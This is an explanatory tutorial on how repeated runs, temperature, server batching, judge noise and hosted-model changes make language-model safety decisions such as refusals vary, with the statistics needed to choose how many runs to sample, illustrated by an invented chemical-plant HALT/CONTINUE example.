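# Prompt calibration for stable language-model decisions in safety-relevant tasks

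## Decision tasks, decision probabilities and what prompt calibration means

Prompt calibration is a pilot stage in experiments on how language models make decisions. A language model is an AI system that generates text, and today's chatbots and software agents are built around one. The same model may give different answers to the same question, and may even refuse a request the first time and carry it out the second. Before a main experiment, researchers therefore often try several wordings, models and ways of reasoning on a small set of scenarios. They pick a combination that gives consistent answers and decide how many times to repeat each scenario.

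The scenarios are decision tasks, in which the model must end with one of a few defined choices. In a refusal task, the model either complies with a user's request or refuses it; complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are separate errors. A moral dilemma offers two courses of action, one of which is sometimes obviously better. In agentic tasks, the model can use tools and take steps in a simulated workplace, where a deadline or profit target creates pressure to break the law. In classification tasks, the model marks a message or an image as safe or unsafe, and in supervision tasks, it lets a process run or stops it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) frames the question as whether the model did the right thing for a specific input. It adds that innocent requests, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, can also lead to harm, so the user's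 intention alone does not determine which choice is right.

The running example, including its numbers, is invented. A language model supervises a chemical plant. One pressure reading has gone above its limit while the other instruments look normal, and the model must end its answer with HALT or CONTINUE. Researchers write three templates for the case. A template is the fixed wording and layout into which they insert each scenario. Template A ends with a plain question, halt or continue. Template B names the two options in the opposite order, and template C presents the case as a shift-log entry with a blank field for the decision. All three contain the same facts and options, and a plant engineer would treat them as the same question. Over a very large number of repetitions, the model ends with HALT 97% of the time under A, 80% under B and 62% under C.

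### From scenario to decision

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary that typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For the text so far, the model computes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

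T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score. Suppose that only two tokens, HALT and CONTINUE, have scores worth considering, and that the score of HALT is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 the probability of HALT is 0.73. At 0.5 it is 0.88, and at 0.1 it exceeds 0.9999. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy choice, in which the top-scoring token always wins. (In practice, answers can still vary at a temperature of zero, for reasons that lie partly in the hardware and software that run the model.)

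Other settings restrict which tokens can be drawn. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists the common ones as top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Grammar-constrained decoding removes every token that would break a required format. In the plant example, it could leave HALT and CONTINUE as the only possible answers.

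The software then draws a token with a pseudo-random number generator, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so each token drawn alters the probabilities of all later ones. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, shows that this procedure samples exactly from the model's probability distribution over whole answers, given the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that distribution includes about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible answers of twenty tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run.

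Most of the differences among those texts are harmless variations in phrasing, but they matter once a program turns the text into an action. In Hydari and Iqbal's main illustration, a customer-support agent receives the same message several times. In one run it asks a clarifying question, in another it checks the account, and in another it recommends escalating the case. Hydari and Iqbal also explain that the output is random in the sense that the software draws it from a distribution, but it can be reproduced by holding constant the model, its input text, the decoding procedure, the numerical environment and the state of the random number generator. Users of a commercial service can seldom hold all of these constant.

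The template determines what text the model receives and what form the answer takes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used a template that requested a verdict in words, a binary judgment, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, an ethical framework from a list of six options, two or three sentences of reasoning, and one sentence stating the principle applied. The order of these fields can matter because, if the model fills them in as listed, the written reasoning comes after the judgment and cannot influence it. Researchers who want reasoning to come first can request it in the template or use a model that generates a thinking trace, which is working text produced before the response. The reasoning strategy is how the model reaches its choice, whether it answers directly or reasons first in one of these ways.

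Finally, a judge, which may be a rule, another model or a person, turns the response into a label. For the plant, a rule that looks for the last word might be enough, but free text needs more than that. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) passed each final response, without the thinking trace, to four safety classifiers. Where they needed a binary label, they recorded a refusal if at least three of the four classifiers agreed that it was one, and counted a two–two tie as compliance.

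Such conventions can change the result considerably. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) collected and categorized 9,000 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The failure rate was 1.3% when only harmful responses counted as failures, and 7.8% for the same responses when failures to refuse and incoherent text counted as well.

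### The decision probability

A run is one complete, independent generation on one prompt. A configuration consists of the model version, template, reasoning strategy, sampling settings and judge. The decision probability is the chance that a run in a given configuration ends in a given choice. In the example, P(HALT) is 0.97, 0.80 or 0.62 depending on the template, so the model's probability of halting is meaningful only for a specified configuration.

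Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave the idea a formal definition, under the name "action likelihood". Many different texts express the same choice: "HALT", "Stop the plant" and "I would shut it down" all count as halting. The action likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that express the choice:

P(choice a | prompt x) = Σ P(text s | prompt x), over all texts s that mean a

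Nobody can compute this sum for answers of any length, because there are too many possible texts and many providers do not disclose token probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues therefore estimated it by sampling M answers, mapping each one to an action, and taking each action's share of the answers.

With M = 1, the share can only be 0 or 1. A single run under template C gives an estimate of 1 with probability 0.62 and 0 with probability 0.38, and neither is close to the true probability. A researcher who ran A and C once each would see HALT both times with probability 0.97 × 0.62, or about 0.60, and would then have no sign that the templates differ.

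Some services now return a probability directly. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a product for questions with bounded answers, and Willison (2026), in *Release*, shows a typical output. A program submitted a picture of two pelicans and asked whether it contained any mammals, and a single call returned a probability of 0.0. That figure is a score for a statement about the picture, whereas a decision probability is how often a model makes a given choice over repeated runs. The two may agree in a particular system, but someone has to check.

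### Within-prompt variance

Let X equal 1 if a run ends in HALT and 0 if it ends in CONTINUE, and let p be the probability of HALT. The mean of X is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the mean of X² is also p. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

Var(X) = p − p² = p(1−p)

The within-prompt variance, p(1−p), measures the variation among runs of the same prompt. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, because every run then ends the same way, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. The probability that two independent runs disagree, one giving HALT and the other CONTINUE, is 2p(1−p), twice the variance.

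| Template | P(HALT) | Within-prompt variance | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.029 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.236 | 0.47 |

Not all published figures use this scale. Ri and colleagues multiply by four so that the maximum is 1, which would put template C at 0.94. Scherrer and colleagues use entropy, another measure of uncertainty, which ranks prompts in the same order when there are two choices. A cruder summary is the majority label, the choice made in most runs of a prompt. In the example it is HALT under all three templates, so a table of majority labels would not distinguish a model that almost always makes the same choice from one that splits almost evenly between the two.

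The formula for two runs assumes that the runs are independent. Broadwater treats this as a working approximation because shared conditions on a provider's servers may correlate the answers. If they do, error margins that assume independence are too narrow.

### Steady answers and right answers

Variance is scatter around an average, while bias is a systematic gap between that average and the quantity the researcher wants to know. More runs do not close this gap. Often the researcher wants to know how the model decides in the plant case regardless of how someone phrases the question. Scherrer and colleagues also define a marginal action likelihood for this purpose, which averages the decision probability over a set of question forms. The analyst has to choose the weights for this average because there is no agreed distribution of how people phrase questions, and different weights can lead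 to different conclusions.

With equal weights on A, B and C, the average P(HALT) is about 0.80. Template A alone gives an estimate that is 0.17 too high, even after ten thousand runs. Template B's estimate is within 0.01 of the average, although its within-prompt variance is more than five times that of A. In this example, then, the template with the most consistent answers is a poor guide to the model's behavior across wordings.

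A stable decision can still be wrong, because correctness depends on a standard outside the model. Suppose the pressure sensor is broken and an abrupt shutdown would itself be dangerous. CONTINUE is then the right choice, and the model is wrong in 97 of 100 runs under template A and in 62 of 100 under template C. Template A is the most stable but also produces the most errors. Broadwater reviewed studies that asked models repeated questions in fields such as medicine and software engineering, and describes the link between correctness and consistency as weak.

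Some tasks have no agreed right answer. Scherrer and colleagues wrote 680 moral scenarios in which neither action is clearly preferable and 687 in which one is. For an ambiguous scenario, a decision probability near 0.5 may be an accurate description of the model, and a researcher who treated the variance as noise would lose that finding. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends that readers of AI safety evaluations ask what the experimenters measured and which claims the measurement supports, two questions taken from laboratory journal clubs. Ninety-seven HALTs in a hundred runs of template A support the claim that the model is steady under that wording, but a claim that it keeps plants safe needs evidence about which plants should have halted.

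### Three meanings of "calibration"

In work on stable decisions, prompt calibration is the pilot stage in which researchers choose the template, model, reasoning strategy and number of runs before the main measurement. Broadwater's pilot repeatedly sampled one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, at several temperatures on a subset of safety prompts to settle the number of repetitions and the test conditions. The main comparison of four models then used about 90 other prompts, held out from the pilot so that choices made there could not be tailored to them. Broadwater used the pilot to look for conditions under which failures would show up, whereas the usual aim is to find the steadiest answers.

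Other authors use nearly the same phrase for prompt improvement. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes an "auto-prompt calibration" that starts from seed prompts, tests candidates on a calibration set over several rounds and outputs the best. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) uses prompt calibration to mean adjusting a prompt's wording to change a model's decisions, and calls the practice non-reproducible because one prompt behaves differently across model versions, providers and temperatures. This seems too strong when a researcher can keep the version and settings constant and run the prompt many times. After a model update, however, template A may no longer give 0.97, so researchers have to repeat the pilot.

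In statistics and machine learning, "calibration" more often refers to the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated in this sense if, for example, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers calculate it by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bands that contain more answers. Another measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) applies both to prompts for moral and safety questions. On short everyday dilemmas, it reports an expected calibration error of 0.031 for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 under one prompting strategy, an average gap of about three percentage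 points. Neither measure directly shows whether a model's decisions are stable. For example, a model that answers HALT in every run with 99% confidence, but is wrong in a third of the scenarios, is perfectly stable and badly calibrated.

Calibration has a third meaning, which is correcting label probabilities for a prompt template's built-in preference. A template may favour one label whatever the scenario, perhaps because of the order of the options. A researcher can estimate this preference by submitting the template with the scenario left blank. Suppose template C then gives HALT a probability of 0.40 and CONTINUE 0.60. Dividing the probabilities for the real scenario by these figures gives 0.62/0.40 = 1.55 and 0.38/0.60 = 0.63, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 raises HALT from 0.62 to 0.71. The correction adjusts the model's output probabilities without changing the prompt.

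Choosing a prompt and correcting its scores can also be done in one step. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), which studies models that label images as safe or unsafe, combined 15 prompts with four ways of treating the score, including leaving it unchanged. It then selected the one of these 60 combinations whose probabilities best matched labelled examples that were not used for fitting. This criterion measures agreement with the labels, so the selected prompt may not be the one whose decisions vary least from run to run.

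## Why the same prompt gives different decisions

Two runs of the same prompt can give different decisions because the software samples different tokens, the server rounds its arithmetic differently, the provider changed the model between runs, or the judge labels the same text differently. These causes need different remedies. For example, extra runs average out random sampling, but they do not help if the model changed halfway through the experiment.

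### Random token choice

At any temperature above zero, the model chooses each token partly by chance. Suppose the plant model replies only HALT or CONTINUE, and its probabilities of halting under templates A, B and C are 0.97, 0.80 and 0.62 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 then raises P(HALT) under template C from 0.62 to 0.73.

Top-p sampling can remove a choice. With p set at 0.95, HALT alone fills the required share under template A, so the software discards CONTINUE, and the 3% chance of continuing doesn't appear in the data. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that developers truncate the distribution because sampling from all of it occasionally picks a very unlikely token, which can spoil the text. Truncation is sensible for prose, but it can delete the rare decisions a safety researcher may be looking for.

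When a model reasons before it decides, the random draws that determine its decision may come long before it states that decision. One word sampled early can turn the reasoning toward halting or continuing, and the final word is then almost certain.

To isolate the effect of sampling, researchers change only the seed, the number that sets the starting state of the random number generator. Two runs with the same seed should produce identical text. If they don't, something other than sampling is causing the difference. Hydari and Iqbal make the same distinction, saying that seeds address sampling, while numerical differences require changes to the serving software.

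On ordinary servers, the two sources of variation combine. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across batch sizes and types of GPU, the processors that run most language models. Numerical differences barely changed probabilities near 0 or 1, but changed those between 0.2 and 0.8 enough to alter the sampled text. A fixed seed reproduces only one draw, so a researcher who runs template C with a single seed gets a repeatable HALT or CONTINUE but learns no more about the 0.62 probability than from any other single run.

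### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Greedy choice involves no random draw, yet its output still varies from run to run, partly because of rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

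Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differing results to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels, the routines that carry out each mathematical operation, split long sums in different ways for batches of different sizes. The batch size changes with traffic, and the rounding changes with it. Each user's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is, although no information leaks from one user's request to another's. A common explanation is that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. The lab considers this explanation incomplete because its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and every result was identical to the last bit.

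The differences are tiny and matter only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

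Researchers can test whether batching causes the differences by sending one prompt repeatedly at temperature zero, comparing the outputs byte by byte, and then repeating the exercise with batch-invariant kernels. Differences that disappear came from batching. The test requires control of the server, and the batch-invariant kernels are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial, a job took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output slowed a whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%, and suggests this as a reason why few providers offer it. Some common software still does. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on the same kernels.

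Greater numerical precision also helps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models greedily on twelve setups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. On a different mathematics test, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only about 1 point, so 9 points is closer to a worst case than to a typical figure. Models that write long reasoning varied more, since each extra token is another chance for a near-tie to go the other way.

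Not every server shortcut has this effect. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and the main model checks them, which saves time. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) compared it with ordinary greedy decoding on tens of thousands of samples and detected no difference in safety behavior, even when the draft model had been trained to behave badly.

### How often batching changes a refusal

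Outputs with different wording may still give the same decision. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changes the decision. Kadadekar ran each prompt at temperature zero under different batch conditions and compared the labels. The study also included ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, to test whether safety decisions changed more often than other outputs.

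In the first experiment, on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, an automated scorer found changed labels on 0.51% of safety items and 0.14% of ordinary ones. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real changes of behavior. In the other 46, the scorer had counted a harmless difference, such as a reworded refusal, as a new decision. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%. A single reviewer made these judgments, so the figure is approximate.

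An extension to 15 models did not confirm that safety decisions are more fragile than others. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as ordinary ones, and the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. Labels changed from complying to refusing 159 times and from refusing to complying 81 times. These figures come from automated scoring without the manual check, so they may also include many false changes. The best warning sign was how often batching changed a model's text at all, which had a correlation of 0.91 with changed safety labels. Researchers can measure this easily, without a judge.

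Kadadekar also reran 55 items whose labels had changed earlier. With standard software 22 of them changed again, and with batch-invariant kernels none did. Because the items were chosen for their instability, the 22-in-55 rate can't be generalized to other prompts, but the drop to zero is strong evidence that batching caused these changes. A further experiment varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect, although it could only have detected an effect of about 4.7 percentage points or more. These results suggest that batching is a minor source of error for refusals in small models, though it can still change individual decisions close to the boundary.

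Small differences can grow more in agentic tasks, because each action changes what the model sees next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents on a set of software problems. Scores based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. The simulated workplace can also affect results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on one coding benchmark between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Both results concern coding ability, and the effect on an agent's decision to break a rule could be much larger or smaller.

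### Unannounced changes to a hosted model

A provider can change a model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes: further training, compression to lower numerical precision, replacement by a smaller model trained to imitate the original, and new hidden instructions. Even changes that look harmless can affect refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that further training on innocuous data can remove a model's safety behavior. They also found that safety scores varied surprisingly with trivial details of that training.

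*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes from outside. The method sends the letter "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services make available. Rounding makes these values fluctuate, so the method averages them over several requests. It then pools the old and new measurements, splits the pool at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a difference as large as the one between the old and new measurements. If random splits almost never do, the model or the system that runs it has probably changed. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

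Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each is one provider's service for one model) hourly for over four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of the 37, 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download, where users might expect the most stability. No provider confirmed a particular change, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

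The total is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at a steady rate, a two-week experiment has about a 3% chance of encountering one, and a three-month project about 19%. The risk is greatest when researchers test one condition after another. If they run template A in the first week and template C in the second, a change in between will look like an effect of the template. Alternating the templates throughout spreads the change over both. Researchers can also request a dated model version, record the time of every run, and repeat a few fixed prompts at the start and end. A shift on those prompts larger than their usual scatter is a reason to rerun the experiment.

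### A judge that disagrees with itself

Most judges in these studies are language models, so their labels vary for the same reasons as any other model output. Researchers isolate this variation by saving the responses and having the judge label them again. Because the responses are the same, any change in the labels must come from the judge.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) repeatedly ran GPT-4.1 as the judge of two models' answers to 500 prompts. The texts and the judge's version stayed the same, the temperature was zero, and all the main runs took place on one day. A rerun changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes nearly cancelled. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved toward one model and 49 toward the other. Changes were concentrated among close calls, occurring on 43%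 of prompts that another run had scored as an exact tie but only about 5% of those with a clear winner.

Other work shows the same contrast between averages and individual labels. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one judge score 200 items per task ten times, and the confidence intervals for the average scores were narrow, at most 0.021 wide. But in *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases on a chatbot benchmark. A flip rate is calculated from individual labels, so judge noise does not cancel out as it does in an average, and each stray label can make a steady prompt look unstable.

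Temperature accounts for part of the problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. At zero, with ten repetitions, the figures were 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan calls this share of verdicts a flip rate, but elsewhere in this discussion the flip rate is a share of prompts. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers, and at least one judge favoured whichever came first, so some of the disagreement reflects the order.

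Asking a judge for only a label also makes its decisions more stable. In Yorke's experiment, setups without written reasoning changed only 2% to 7% of outcomes on a rerun. However, choosing the simplest setup for its consistency would also have changed the standard of judgment. That setup declared a tie on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the standard judge, and lowered the overall score by four points.

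Yagubyan deliberately selected closely matched pairs, and choosing the better of two good answers is probably harder than recognizing a refusal. These rates therefore likely overstate the noise in refusal labels, which Erik Larsen measured directly.

### Larsen's study of refusal stability

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from two public collections. The prompts were plain requests without added tricks. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 20 responses per prompt per model and 70,080 overall. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

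The study's main measure, the Safety Stability Index (SSI), is the share of a prompt's responses that carry its most common label:

SSI = (number of responses with the most common label) / (total number of responses)

A prompt with 15 refusals, 3 partial answers and 2 compliant ones has an SSI of 0.75. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the average SSI over all 20 responses ranged from 0.938 to 0.965 across the models, and between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable. The flip rate, the share of prompts whose responses received more than one label, was 18.4% for Gemma 3 and between 26% and 28% for the other three models.

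Those totals mix temperatures. The flip rates for five seeds at one temperature are lower:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

On average the rate rises from 7.8% to 19.4%, and the mean SSI falls from 0.977 to 0.942. Part of the gap between this table and the 20-response totals arises because more runs give a rare label more chances to appear. A prompt the model refuses 97% of the time will show a flip in 14% of five-run tests and in 46% of twenty-run tests, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

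Requests for copyrighted text were less stable, with a mean SSI of 0.57, than the small group of self-harm requests, which had a mean of 0.99. Larsen sorted the prompts into these categories by keyword, so the boundaries are rough, but the pattern fits the idea that decisions vary more when it is unclear what counts as harm. Larsen also found that prompts with more compliance were less stable. This is partly due to how stability is defined, because when a model refuses nearly everything, any compliance makes the decisions on a prompt less unanimous.

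Decisions sometimes flip even at temperature zero, where all five seeds should give the same answer. Larsen compared the responses of two models byte by byte. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%. Most of the differences did not change the decision. Qwen's text varied on over 80% of prompts, but its label varied on only 9.2%.

When all five responses to a prompt were identical, any difference in their labels came from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen, so it alone caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero. If Qwen's rate of 5.8% applied to all 876 prompts, the judge alone would cause about 51 flips, although responses that match exactly may not be typical. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

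The number of categories also affects the flip rate. With three labels, the average flip rate over all 20 responses was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4%, less than half the three-label rate, when they counted as refusals. Changing the judge had a smaller effect. The Llama model's flip rate was 32% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 27.3% with Claude.

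Larsen also tested how often the majority label from a small sample of a prompt's 20 responses matched the majority label from all 20. For the Llama model, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, one run matched for 92.5% of prompts, three runs for 95.1%, five for 96.3% and ten for 97.8%. At a fixed temperature, a single run matched the majority of five seeds for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

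These percentages somewhat overstate agreement because the reference set includes the sample. A sample of ten runs makes up half of the twenty it is compared with, and fresh runs would agree less often. The twenty runs also come from four different temperatures, so their majority label does not describe any single configuration. As in the plant example, the majority label does not show how evenly a prompt's runs split, and five seeds per temperature are too few to measure that. All four models are small by current standards, and the study gives no evidence about how stable refusals are in much larger models.

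### What temperature zero hides

Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses, and given the study's figures, a researcher who wants steady answers would set the temperature to zero. This makes the decisions more repeatable by changing what the researcher measures. In the one-word version of the plant example, HALT is the more likely token under all three templates, so at temperature zero the model halts every time under each template. Template C then looks exactly as safe as template A, even though the model has a 38% chance of continuing under template C at a temperature of 1.

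With longer answers, the greedy decision may not be the most common one. Suppose the plant model reasons before it decides, and its reasoning can open in three ways. The most likely opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to CONTINUE nine times in ten. The other two have a probability of 0.3 each and lead to HALT nine times in ten. At a temperature of 1, the model halts in 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 58% of runs. Greedy choice always takes the most likely opening, and if it then follows the most likely continuation to CONTINUE, a researcher will never see the model halt.

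Repeating the greedy run does not recover the model's probabilities. The two wordings must have been almost tied, and the eight texts in a thousand that said "New York City" reflect how often the server's batches happened to give that wording the higher score. They do not mean that the model gave those words a probability of 0.8%.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against deterministic output in general. They say that a language model defines a distribution over answers, so an evaluation that checks one answer per prompt will miss rare but dangerous ones. They would rather have stable distributions, where the frequency of each outcome stays the same across days and servers, and stable meaning, where the wording may vary but the decision does not. Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, treats different answers to identical requests as a fault to fix.

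The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Joshi and colleagues make a strong case against relying on greedy decoding, but batch-invariant kernels do not require greedy decoding. A researcher can use these kernels to run a model at a temperature of 1 with a hundred different seeds, and get a hundred varied answers that anyone with the same setup can reproduce exactly. The answers then show the model's distribution without server noise, which the kernels remove.

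The right temperature for a measurement depends on how the model will be used. If the plant's operator will run it at zero, greedy decisions are the relevant ones, though they describe only the exact wording tested, and a slight rephrasing could change the decision when two options are nearly tied. If the operator will run it at 1, a pilot at zero estimates the wrong quantity, however steady its results. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs at a temperature above zero, when resources allow, and reporting the average with error bars. They recommend single greedy runs only when researchers can compute in 32-bit precision.

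## How many runs a decision probability needs

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Three runs will almost always show what the plant model usually does under template A, where it halts 97% of the time. Estimating a probability near one half to within five percentage points takes 385 runs. To show that a model continues in at most about 1% of cases, a researcher needs about 300 runs with no CONTINUE.

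Many evaluations still use one run, but Wadi and Fredette (2025) call for repeated sampling in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked older OpenAI models each data-science question 100 times and found that a single run was close to a coin toss on the least stable questions. They leave open how many repetitions are enough. For a two-way decision with independent runs, this can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

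### Estimating a probability to within a margin

Suppose that n runs produce k HALTs. The estimate of p is the share p̂ = k/n. Each run has variance p(1−p), so the average of n independent runs has variance p(1−p)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

When n is large, p̂ falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. Setting 1.96 × SE equal to the desired margin m and solving for n gives

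n = 1.96² × p(1−p) / m²

| True P(HALT) | Runs for ±0.10 | Runs for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97 | 385 |
| 0.62 (template C) | 91 | 363 |
| 0.80 (template B) | 62 | 246 |
| 0.97 (template A) | 12 | 45 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many runs. Since p is unknown in advance, a cautious researcher plans for p = 0.5, where the variance is greatest.

The figures for template A are too optimistic because the formula uses a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for probabilities near 0 and 1. There is a 25% chance that all 45 runs end in HALT. The estimate is then 1, the estimated standard error is zero, and the 95% confidence interval (a range built to contain the true value in 95% of experiments) extends from 1 to 1. This interval excludes the true value of 0.97, since the model continues in 3% of runs.

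The Wilson interval avoids the problem. It keeps every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, but calculates the standard error from that candidate value instead of from p̂. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Twenty HALTs in twenty runs give a Wilson interval from 0.84 to 1. For nineteen in twenty, the simple interval runs from 0.85 to an impossible 1.05, and the Wilson interval from 0.76 to 0.99. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and runs from 0.75 to 0.999. It is usually a little wider than the Wilson interval because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true p.

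*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that simple 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The error is much larger when a model nearly always makes the same decision. With 100 runs and a true probability of 0.97, the simple interval contains the true value about 80% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 97%.

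### Finding the majority label

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know which choice is more common. Let p be the probability of that choice and let n be odd, so that there are no ties. The majority of the runs is right if more than half of them show the more common choice:

P(right) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n+1)/2 to n

C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. For three runs the sum is p³ + 3p²(1−p).

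| Probability of the more common choice | Three runs right | Five runs right | Runs needed to be right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 99.7% | 99.97% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 97% | 99% | 1 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 94% | 5 |
| 0.62 | 68% | 72% | 29 |
| 0.60 | 65% | 68% | 41 |
| 0.55 | 57% | 59% | 165 |

(At 0.80, three runs reach 89.6%, just short of the target.)

Three runs are plenty when the model nearly always makes the same decision on a prompt, but they are nearly useless when its decisions are divided, and a researcher can't reliably distinguish these cases from three runs. When the more common choice has probability p = 0.6, all three runs agree 28% of the time, and in almost a quarter of those cases they agree on the less common choice. Larsen's small samples matched the majority label so often because most of the refusal prompts were far from an even split.

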